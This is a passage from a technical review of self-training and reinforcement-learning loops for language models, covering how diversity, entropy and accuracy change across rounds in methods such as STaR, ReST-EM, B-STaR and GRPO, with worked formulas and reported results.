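A related safeguard is to add a few solutions from the original model to each round's data, which biologists would call immigration. Gilestro gives a formula for its effect. If each round mixes m samples from a fixed source with n inherited ones, variety settles at a fraction m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²) of the source's level. With n = 6 and m = 1, that is 63%, so D would settle at about 0.21 instead of falling towards zero. The number of added samples matters much more than their share of the data. Even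 for very large n, one sample per round preserves 67%. A rare strategy gets less protection. Only 5% of the original model's correct solutions use C, so with one added per round, C would take about twenty rounds to reappear after being lost.

### Too many easy problems, and nothing from unsolved ones

Easy problems are over-represented in the training set unless the method caps the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, this gives easy problems far more influence on what it learns. The imbalance wouldn't matter if each problem had its own distribution.

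Liu and colleagues analyse a stricter rule that makes up to m attempts at each problem and keeps only the first success, so a problem with success rate P contributes an example with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ. At m = 32, a problem with a 90% success rate almost always contributes an example, and one with a 5% success rate does so 81% of the time. More attempts per problem therefore make the training set more balanced as well as larger.

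No cap helps with a problem that the model always fails. The formula for q divides by P, so q is undefined when P is zero, and Liu and colleagues assume that P is positive. In practice, a very small P is almost as bad, because all the sampled attempts will usually fail. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) notes that such problems provide no positive reward.

Such problems can still become solvable if skills carry over from other problems, as the block-stacking results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest. Without that transfer, the model can improve only on problems it sometimes solves, because filtering removes nothing from the problems it always solves and leaves no training data for the unsolved ones. Each successful round moves some problems into the always-solved group, so fewer remain that can improve the model.

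### How repetition and truncation sharpen a model

It might seem obvious that a model becomes more certain when it trains on its own outputs, but on average it doesn't have to. For unfiltered samples from the current model, the expected gradient is

Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Some samples push the model one way and others push it back. The same reasoning applies to the correct responses after filtering. For those, log p(y) = log P + log q(y), and the average gradient of the second term is zero. What remains is ∇log P, which raises the total probability of success and contains no separate preference for A over C. (An actual step in that direction can still change their ratio, an effect that matters more in online reinforcement learning.)

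The argument requires each sample to be a fresh, exact draw from the current model. The common practice of training on the same response several times violates this, because the model changes after the first pass and the response is no longer a draw from it. Truncated sampling, also common, violates it too. The popular top-p method samples only from the most probable next tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of p. If a single token decided between A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, top-p sampling at 0.95 would never produce C.

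Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured both effects in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, for five rounds. The standard version sampled at temperature 1 with top-p of 0.95 and made two passes over the answers. They tracked the average entropy per token on the answers the model generated:

| Training loop | Share of entropy kept per round | Runs |
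|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 0.795 | 3 |
| Two passes, no truncation | 0.856 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 0.881 | 3 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 0.944 | 3 |
| One pass, no truncation | 1.003 | 1 |

Under the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds. Most of the drop came from training on the same answers more than once. Extra training explains part of this effect, but two passes over half the answers reduced entropy more than one pass over all of them, with the same number of steps. Truncation strengthens its own effect over time. At the start, 73% of tokens had a first choice so probable that the sampler always picked it, and after five rounds 90% did. Without repetition or truncation, entropy stayed flat, as the calculation predicts, although that result comes from one run.

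The experiment did not filter answers for correctness, and it used answers of at most 32 tokens with the model's reasoning mode turned off. So it is good evidence that repetition and truncation can sharpen a model without a verifier, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a loop like STaR. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers that the model was most confident about, the model retained 0.830 of its entropy per round, compared with 0.881 for a random half. A model also tends to be more confident in its correct answers, so a correctness filter could add a milder version of the same effect, though this is a guess from a single run.

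Sampling at a temperature below 1 causes a similar problem. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) derives that if a model samples at temperature T and then fits those samples exactly, its new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1/T. This compounds with each round. At T = 0.7, again assuming a single token decides the strategy, an 80/15/5 split becomes roughly 90/8/2 after one round, and strategy A has over 99% after three.

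ReST-EM sampled at this temperature for up to three rounds, and its pass@k went up at every k tested. Real fine-tuning must therefore either do less damage than the formula implies or do damage that pass@k doesn't measure, such as losing B and C on a problem that A still solves.

### When theory predicts improvement

The training loop needs a model with some minimum ability to start from. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) calculate this minimum in *RL-STaR* for a simplified version of STaR without hints. In their simplified version, a reasoning path has a fixed number of steps, and each step has M possible outcomes, exactly one of which is correct. The language model chooses each step by looking only at the previous one. With probability δ, which represents its skill at that step, it takes the correct step, and otherwise it picks one of the M outcomes at random.

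If δ is above zero at every step, every step improves in every round and accuracy approaches 100%. This still happens if one step starts at the level of pure guessing, because the first round lifts it above chance. With two or more such steps, the theory predicts no improvement.

Repeated filtering and training can increase the share of sound reasoning in the model's own data. In the smallest case, a problem has two steps with two options each, and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right with probability 0.36. Both are wrong with probability 0.16, and the errors then cancel out to give the correct answer. The filter keeps both kinds of path, but both steps are right in 69% of the paths it keeps. After exact fitting, the model gets each step right 69% of the time, then 84%, 96% and 99.8% in the following rounds.

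Chang and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 and two other small models on tasks such as converting short decimal numbers to binary. They first retrained the models to match the theory's assumptions. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models gave extra probability to the steps most common in the data. When two steps were at chance, accuracy rose somewhat, contrary to the theory, but never came close to 100%.

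The least realistic assumption is that the model sees only the previous step. Real models read the question and everything they have written so far. When Chang and colleagues drop the assumption in the two-step example, the model learns in one round to give the right answer to each question whatever the middle step was. Every path then passes the check, including the 31% with a wrong middle step, so later rounds change nothing. Chang and colleagues argue that real models rely mostly on recent steps and so come close to the assumption. That may be true for arithmetic, but it seems less safe to assume for multiple-choice questions, where STaR's examples include correct answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

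The theory also assumes that each problem has only one correct path, apart from variants that can be merged into one. We can use it to determine when reasoning gets more accurate, but not whether alternative strategies survive.

Liu and colleagues make no assumption about individual steps. They prove a minimum accuracy for each round, given the accuracy x of the round before. Leaving out a small correction, it has the form

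F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x

Here γ is the share of problems that are much harder than the average, and k shrinks as the number of problems per round grows. A more accurate model produces more solutions that pass the filter, and the larger training set raises the guarantee for the next round. With made-up values of γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% has a guaranteed accuracy of 32% after one round, then 60%, 69% and 71%, where the guarantee levels off. Below a starting accuracy of about 5%, the guarantee doesn't grow. So the theory predicts steady improvement only for tasks of moderate difficulty. But the guarantee is a worst-case bound, so its leveling off doesn't prove that the model's accuracy will level off too.

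In all these analyses, an outside check decides what is correct. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study what a model can gain without one. The model scores its own responses, in the main analysis by their probability, and then trains on the highest-scoring of N samples per prompt. They call this sharpening. Sharpening adds no new information, but it can still help, because finding a model's most probable response can take an impractical amount of computation even though scoring any given response is easy.

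Sharpening works only if the most probable response y* appears in the samples often enough. The coverage coefficient measures how rare y* is by averaging 1/p(y* | x) over prompts. If y* has a probability of 0.16 on every prompt, the coefficient is about 6. If that probability falls to 0.0001 on one prompt in a hundred, the coefficient rises to about 106. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Training on the best of N samples comes close to that minimum. They also show that a reinforcement-learning method that deliberately explores can sometimes work with less coverage.

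A loop with a verifier has an easier requirement than sharpening because any correct response will do, and the first one takes 1/P attempts on average. Ideal filtering also keeps the 80/15/5 split among correct strategies, while ideal sharpening puts nearly all the probability on one response, even if that response is wrong. Whether the most probable response tends to be right has to be tested empirically. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, correct solutions tended to be more probable than incorrect ones, and across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding.

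### What "locally optimal" can mean here

When a model always solves a problem, its expected reward on that problem is already 1, the highest possible value. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies reach this maximum and that the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. For example, a policy that uses only A scores the same as the 80/15/5 mix. For such a problem, it is therefore misleading to describe a loop that has levelled off as stuck in a local optimum, a point where every small change makes things worse.

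The mix earns no more reward than using only A or only C, but it is closer to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats, compared with 1.83 for only A and 4.61 for only C. Ideal filtering ends at the mix because of how it updates the model.

When a model almost never solves a problem, "plateau" is a more accurate term than "fixed point" because the slope is tiny but still positive. In a simple softmax policy with one correct response, the slope of the success rate P with respect to that response's logit is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. At the lower success rate, a training loop that samples responses would need 10,000 attempts on average to find one correct response.

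A loop can even stop at a point that isn't locally optimal. In the model with shared strategy weights, suppose all the weight is on C. Any shift towards A would raise average accuracy, but the model never samples A, so nothing in the training data could cause the shift.

Trade-offs appear when a model can't represent the ideal mix exactly, which is presumably the usual case. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a toy problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions among correct responses. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of the probability on a single response. Training on reward alone, or with a sufficiently weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, selects the second policy.

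## What was measured as the loops levelled off

Theory suggests several reasons why a training loop might stop improving, and an accuracy curve doesn't show which one applies. Many loops stall early. In *EvoCoT* (2025), for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds of self-training but did not rise further in the third. In *B-STaR* (2024), Zeng, Huang and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking exploration and exploitation over nine rounds. By exploration they mean whether the model still wrote varied correct solutions, and by exploitation, whether the reward could still pick those solutions out.

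### Measures beyond pass@1

Pass@K-S is the share of problems for which K samples include at least S different correct responses. With S = 1 it is ordinary pass@k. A higher S gives more weight to problems that the model solves fairly reliably. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and never repeats itself, 32 attempts include at least one correct response 81% of the time but include at least four only 7% of the time. A rise in Pass@32-4 can therefore come from better accuracy as well as more variety.

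Reward@K-S measures how well the reward selects correct responses. It is the share of problems for which the reward's S top-ranked responses out of K are all correct.

The third measure, distinct equations, comes from *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024). It is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. If four solutions each contain the same three equations, 3 of the 12 equations are different, so the score is 0.25.

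This ratio tends to fall as a model gets more accurate, even if its mix of strategies stays the same. If each strategy uses a single equation, the earlier 80/15/5 split between strategies A, B and C would give an average of 2.2 different equations in ten correct solutions, a ratio of 0.22. Twenty correct solutions would contain 2.6 on average, a ratio of 0.13.

### Nine rounds on competition mathematics

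Zeng and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, an open model, and fine-tuned it for one pass on human-written solutions to MATH problems. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 11,500 problems at a temperature of 1.0, then trained for 500 steps on those that passed a filter. Each round continued from the previous round's model, optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, a variant known as online RFT, whereas STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model.

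The study compared two filters. One checked only the final answer. The other also used a process reward model, a second network trained to judge each step of a solution. It scored each solution by its lowest step score, between −1 and 1, and added 1 if the final answer was correct. Solutions that scored above 0 went into the training set. Nearly every solution with a correct answer therefore passes, but so does one with a wrong answer if the reward model rates all its steps above 0.

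With the answer check alone, accuracy gains shrank and the distinct-equations score fell steeply. Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined. With the reward model added, the distinct-equations score held up. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the answer check leaves the model with similar reasoning paths, while step scores favour good paths of different kinds. The wrong solutions that pass the second filter may also affect the result. Reward@K-S kept rising on MATH, so Zeng and colleagues concluded that exploration was the bottleneck.

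Their main comparison used 64 samples per problem and tested the models on 500 MATH problems:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Online RFT, answer check | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Iterative RFT, answer check | 24.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT, answer check and reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

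Online RFT with the answer check raised pass@1 by 6 points and lowered pass@32 by 3.6, which is the expected pattern. But the drop in pass@32 is only 18 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Iterative RFT, which differs mainly in resetting the optimiser each round, raised pass@32 with the same answer check. On GSM8K, online RFT left pass@32 almost unchanged, at 88.1 compared with 88.5. These results are good evidence that the solutions became more alike, but weak evidence that the model could solve fewer problems.

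### Resetting the temperature and threshold each round

B-STaR is also the name of the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose. It chooses a new sampling temperature and reward threshold before every round, using a measure called the balance score. If the filter selects n responses to a problem, and n′ of them are correct and different from one another, the score is

balance = min(n′ / n\*, 1) · n′ / n

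The first factor is higher when there are enough correct solutions, and the second is higher when there are few wrong ones. The target n\* is the number of training examples wanted per round divided by the number of problems, rounded up. Here, 67,500 / 11,500 rounds up to 6.

If the filter keeps two correct solutions and nothing else, the score is 2/6 × 2/2 = 0.33. Keeping six correct solutions and two wrong ones gives 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. Keeping all 64 attempts when 16 are correct gives 1 × 16/64 = 0.25. The first factor is capped at 1, so 30 correct solutions to an easy problem raise it no higher than six do.

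Before each round, B-STaR tries a grid of temperatures and thresholds on 600 training problems and uses the pair with the highest average score. The selected temperature was 0.5 in the first round, 0.8 in the second, and between 0.9 and 1.1 from the third round on. The threshold moved only from 0 to −0.1. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to get enough answers right, while a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep its solutions varied.

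The fairest baseline is online RFT with the same reward model, which scored 23.2 on pass@1 and 62.6 on pass@32. B-STaR reached 27.8 and 67.2. Adding the reward model to online RFT had raised pass@32 by 5.4 points but pass@1 by only 0.2, so most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came from changing the settings. Resetting only one of them gave part of the benefit:

| Settings reset each round | GSM8K pass@1 | MATH pass@1 |
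|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Threshold only | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Temperature only | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both | 53.8 | 27.8 |

The order of the settings also matters. Online RFT that used a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1 from the first round onward reached only 40.4 on GSM8K and 18.2 on MATH. None of the 20 fixed combinations in a separate grid search matched B-STaR.

The improvement on GSM8K is more than three times its standard error, but the one on MATH is less than twice its standard error because the test set is smaller. Gains were smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on which B-STaR scored 29.2 on MATH against 28.2 for the best baseline, and 61.6 on GSM8K against 60.2. These are the highest scores each method reached during training. A better schedule may therefore matter less when the starting model is stronger, although one comparison can't establish that.

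### Which kinds of variety fell

Wu, Li and Liu examined variety under three training methods. Iterative supervised fine-tuning is the rejection-sampling loop. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and makes the correct one more probable relative to the incorrect one. The third method alternates between fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers sampled 50 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.75 and labelled them by checking their answers.

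All three methods raised pass@1 on most tasks, and progress usually stopped after four or five rounds. The biggest gain for Mistral-7B on GSM8K came from alternating the methods, which took accuracy from 61.8% to 72.8%. The researchers measured the variety of Mistral's solutions in three ways:

- **Wording:** the share of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity between solutions, according to a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors that can be compared.
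- **Mathematics:** the distinct-equations ratio.

All three fell over the rounds for every method, among both correct and incorrect solutions. DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than supervised fine-tuning.

The number of solutions doesn't explain the drop in the equation ratio among incorrect solutions. As accuracy rises, there are fewer incorrect solutions per problem, which should raise their equation ratio, but it fell. The measure of meaning is also less sensitive to the number of solutions, since an average over pairs doesn't shrink just because there are more pairs. However, none of the three measures identifies strategies. Two solutions can have similar embeddings and still differ in the one step that matters.

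Wu, Li and Liu also looked at the test problems that a later model solved by greedy decoding but the first fine-tuned model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the loop mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. This analysis covers only problems newly solved by greedy decoding, so it gives little evidence about very hard problems.

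To test transfer, they trained on GSM8K and evaluated on MATH algebra problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with supervised fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. They also calculated a group disparity:

(accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

The disparity grew for all three methods. Wu, Li and Liu argue that DPO improved the model on easy problems but made it worse on hard ones, but a growing disparity doesn't prove that. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on level 1 problems and from 10% to 11% on level 5 problems, the disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model has improved on both.

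Lower variety doesn't always bring worse transfer. The much larger LLaMA-2-70B again lost variety when trained with the alternating method, and its GSM8K accuracy declined after the fourth round, but its accuracy on the MATH problems went up. Wu, Li and Liu attribute the difference to model size. This run also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which might have protected the model's other abilities.

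### Comparison with lighter fine-tuning

Whether self-training narrows a model depends partly on what we compare it with. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 models on GSM8K. Their version of expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and retrained the original model on the rest. They also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A model trained for four passes over the human-written solutions served as the starting point for PPO and generated the first samples for expert iteration.

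| Training of the 7B model | Greedy accuracy | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, two passes | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Human solutions, four passes | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| PPO after four passes | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Expert iteration | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Both self-training methods improved greedy accuracy and pass@96 compared with four passes of fine-tuning. Compared with two passes, PPO raised pass@96 by only one point and expert iteration by four. Much of the apparent gain in coverage therefore recovered what the model had lost in the last two passes. The model fine-tuned for two passes also wrote more varied solutions, averaging 3.7 different correct ones per training problem in 96 attempts, compared with 2.9 after four passes.

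Expert iteration levelled off after two rounds when the model had first been fine-tuned on human solutions, and after four or five when it hadn't. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond what pretraining and fine-tuning had already taught them. But their results are more consistent with ReST-EM's higher pass@k than with a general rule that each round narrows the model, and they don't show that self-training reduces coverage.

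### When accuracy collapses

A loop can also lose the accuracy it has gained. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming with plain REINFORCE and a reward of 1 or 0 from automatic tests. In one 200-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. The training problems came from the same distribution throughout.

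Lin then started new 20-step runs from saved copies of the model. The run from step 50 ended at 81%, the one from step 100 at 77% and the one from step 150 at zero. So the model could still recover after it had begun to decline, but it did not recover within 20 steps once it had collapsed.

Adding a fixed KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference policy, didn't help. In three consecutive 50-step runs, plain REINFORCE ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, while REINFORCE with the penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each new run to the damaged model from the end of the previous one.

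The main experiments chained ten runs of 20 steps, with 16 attempts per problem, and repeated each chain with different random seeds:

| Method | Model | Pass@1 at the end of the chain | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 3B | 4.9% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with checks between runs | 3B | 9.5% | 5 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 7B | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with checks between runs | 7B | 13.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 7B | 22.2% | 3 |
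| GRPO | 7B | 20.7% | 5 |

The checks between runs compared each run's final score with its peak and could shorten or reject the next run. Early stopping passed the best saved model to the next run and shortened that run to three steps past the previous run's peak. GRPO did better than REINFORCE because it preserved more progress between runs. Within a run, pass@1 still ended about 17 points below its peak on average, a similar drop to REINFORCE's.

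The 17-point gap may not mean that the model got worse. The peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings, so some gap would appear anyway, and random variation with a standard deviation of about 9 points per step would be enough to produce all of it. The results also depend heavily on the test set. After five plain REINFORCE runs, the 7B model averaged 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another, while an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets. The fall to zero in the 200-step run is too large to be noise of this kind, but it comes from one seed. Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of variety in the solutions but didn't measure variety.

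### Separating the explanations of a plateau

The simplest explanation for a plateau is that the test leaves little room for improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that scored 89.5% on 200 grade-school problems before training and 90.5% after. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points, so the one-point gain has a standard error of 3.0 points and can't be distinguished from zero. A ceiling may also hide changes in pass@32 on GSM8K, where every method that Zeng and colleagues tested scored between 88% and 94%. A ceiling can't explain the plateau on MATH, because the baselines levelled off below 25% and B-STaR scored higher on the same problems.

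A fixed or unreliable reward could also limit a loop's gains. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* by changing the reward partway through. They used DPO to train Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, with preference pairs based on the model's judgments of its own solutions. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and 43.3% after two. A third round of the same kind reached 44.1% at best, but a third round using the true answers to judge solutions reached 52.6%. So the model could still learn a good deal from its own solutions, but its unreliable judgments had limited its gains.

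This explanation is less convincing for loops that already check answers against a key. When Havrilla and colleagues added a learned reward to expert iteration, greedy accuracy stayed at 0.48. Adding one to PPO raised it only from 0.44 to 0.46. B-STaR also did better than online RFT with the same reward model, so the reward model alone didn't set the limit there, although the threshold affected how well the loop used it.

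Another possibility is that the loop runs out of useful problems and overfits to the ones it has. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) compared training sets of equal size. One contained only problems that the model failed with greedy decoding but solved within eight samples, and another contained only problems that it already solved greedily. On the logic benchmark LogiQA 2.0, the first set raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 50.3% to 62.6%, and the second raised it to 55.8%. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved with either set. It failed greedily but succeeded within eight samples on only about 2% of the test problems, so it had little left to learn from this kind of search.

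Training can also make a model fail problems it used to solve. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on recovered failures from MATH, overall accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Their figures imply that new correct answers added about 7.0 points on problems that sampling had been able to solve and 0.9 on problems where all eight samples had failed, while new errors on problems the model had previously got right took away 4.6. If the supply of recoverable problems shrinks while losses like these continue, accuracy will level off.

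To tell a shortage of problems apart from too little training, we need to hold the amount of training fixed. Liu, Qian and Chen did this by comparing 188 MATH problems seen four times each with 94 seen eight times each. The gain was 2.9 points with the larger set and 2.3 with the smaller, a difference well within the margin of error. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has a model continue from the beginnings of its own failed attempts, and tested whether refreshing those beginnings helps. Accuracy peaked at 44.5%, and 600 more steps on the same beginnings brought no improvement, while 600 steps on new ones raised it to 45.0%. Both results point towards a shortage of fresh material, but the effects are small. B-STaR and its baselines drew on the same 11,500 problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the difference between them.

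Lost diversity is the remaining explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from B-STaR, where changing only the temperature schedule raised accuracy on both benchmarks. However, the schedule also lowered the temperature in the early rounds, which would have helped the model get more answers right. A cleaner test would give the model the same number of correct solutions per problem and vary only how many strategies they use.

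Havrilla and colleagues instead varied the starting point, running PPO on the model trained for two passes over the human solutions and on the one trained for four. The two-pass model wrote more varied solutions and gained more, with greedy accuracy rising from 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.41 to 0.44 for the four-pass model. Their final accuracies were close, but the two-pass model kept a higher pass@96, at 0.80 compared with 0.77. In that experiment, early variety mattered more for whether the model could solve a problem given many attempts than for where its single-attempt accuracy levelled off.

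## How online reinforcement learning concentrates on a few correct paths

Unlike a rejection-sampling loop, online reinforcement learning draws new rollouts from the current policy for every batch and also lowers the probability of incorrect ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, isolated the benefit of fresh samples by comparing RFT with a version that always sampled from the model being trained. The two did about equally well at first, when the model had barely changed, but the online version did clearly better later.

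An online update also tends to give the biggest boost to whichever correct strategy the model already uses most, while ideal filtering keeps the proportions of correct strategies fixed.

### One GRPO update

PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this network and compares each rollout with others for the same problem:

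1. **Sampling.** The policy writes a group of G rollouts for each problem in the batch.
2. **Scoring.** In RLVR, a verifier gives each rollout a reward R of 1 or 0. (DeepSeekMath itself used a learned reward model.)
3. **Normalising.** GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std.
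4. **Updating.** Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one.

Suppose two rollouts in a group of ten are correct. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 2 and each incorrect one has −0.5. In general, if a share p of the group is correct, correct rollouts have an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and incorrect ones have −√(p/(1−p)), so the advantages always sum to zero over the group. A rare success is therefore reinforced strongly. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.38.

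The update also limits how much a policy can learn from one batch. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. Each token contributes

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the objective, where clip keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct rollout gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as probable as before, and a token in an incorrect rollout gets none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. For a token that starts at 0.5 the upper limit is 0.6, but for one that starts at 0.01 it is only 0.012. Clipping matters only when training takes several gradient steps on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch of rollouts, so r was always 1.

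The original objective also includes a KL penalty, which many later runs leave out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, drops it to encourage exploration.

### Groups without a signal

If the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Without a KL penalty or some other extra term, such a group contributes no gradient.

If each rollout is correct with probability p, a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect rollouts with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. This is 83% when p is 0.20, but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Some training recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum*, filter out groups that are all correct or all incorrect so that every group in a batch provides a training signal.

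GRPO therefore has the same stopping points as a rejection-sampling loop. The difference lies in how the policy gets there.

### Why the common strategy pulls ahead

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the observation, which Dymetman also makes, that the reward doesn't determine how a policy divides its probability among correct responses. The sampling and the update rule determine that division instead.

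To see how, suppose each strategy has its own logit z, which training can adjust separately. Raising the log-probability of a rollout that used strategy j pushes zⱼ up by 1 − pⱼ and every other logit down by its own probability. Now multiply by the advantages and add up the whole group. The terms in −pⱼ cancel because the advantages sum to zero, which leaves

Δzⱼ = η · Nⱼ · A⁺

for a correct strategy, where η is the learning rate, Nⱼ is the number of rollouts that used strategy j, and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The expected value of Nⱼ is G · pⱼ, so the expected change in the log-ratio of A to B is roughly

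η · G · A⁺ · (p_A − p_B)

In the running example, strategies A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, so the success rate is 0.20 and A⁺ is 2. In units of ηG, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02, so the log-ratio of A to B drifts upwards by 2 × (0.16 − 0.03) = 0.26. Ideal filtering adds the same amount, ln 5, to each log-probability, so it leaves the ratio unchanged.

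We can also write the drift in terms of each strategy's share s of the correct responses:

η · G · √(p(1−p)) · (s_A − s_B)

In the example, that is 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.26, as before. Chance variation in a group of eight reduces the average to about 0.22, but the direction is the same. The gap in shares grows as A becomes more common, which is why Lochab and colleagues describe the divergence as compounding. But the square root shrinks as the problem becomes easier, from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 99%, so the drift fades before A takes over completely.

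Following the expected update in very small steps gives this path, if we treat all wrong answers as a single option:

| Success rate | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Probability of C per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 88% | 9% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

C becomes more probable at first, because so much probability shifts away from the wrong answers that every correct strategy gains. Later, C loses probability to A. If the shares had stayed at 80/15/5, C would have reached almost 5% per attempt by the last row. The learning rate changes how quickly the policy moves along this path, but not the path itself. With many different wrong answers instead of one, A would be even further ahead at each success rate.

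The drift occurs because the training data changes with the policy. When a model is fine-tuned on a fixed set of solutions, the push towards A stops once the model uses A as often as the set does. Online training has no such fixed target, because a policy that uses A more often also produces more examples of A. The penalty on incorrect rollouts doesn't cause the drift, since plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 drifts in the same direction.

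Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible once a strategy's probability is far below 1/G, because a group then almost never includes it. This slightly overstates the problem, since a sample that happened to use the strategy would still earn a large advantage, but training could easily end before one appears.

### A toy experiment, and what it assumes

Lochab and colleagues tested this mechanism on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a separate logit for each. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each:

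| Starting split among correct outputs | Output that came to dominate | Entropy left among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 57/29/14 | The first, in all five runs | 16% of the maximum |
| 41/32/27 | The first, in all five runs | 32% of the maximum |
| 33/33/33 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given |

The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout. When the outputs start out equally likely, the expected change in each one's probability is zero, but chance gives one output a small lead and the updates then enlarge it.

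The middle row is the best evidence that this is more than random loss. If the loss were random, as in genetic drift, an option that starts with a 41% share would take over in 41% of runs, and in all five runs only about 1% of the time. But the collapse was incomplete, since entropy was 32% of the maximum, about the same as for a 91/7/2 split.

A language model differs from the toy policy in two relevant ways. Its strategies share parameters and often their opening steps, so an update that favours A may also make B more likely. It also sees each problem far less often. The toy policy got 300 updates on one problem, whereas the language-model runs in the same paper made two passes over 10,000 problems with eight rollouts each time, or 16 rollouts per problem. Two passes are too few for a feedback loop to build up much on a single problem, so if this mechanism narrows real models, it must work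 mainly through strategies that many problems share, as in Liu's shared-weights model.

The derivation also leaves out any KL penalty, which would discourage the model from moving away from the starting model. Lochab and colleagues instead respond to the drift by penalizing uneven splits.

### What a KL penalty preserves

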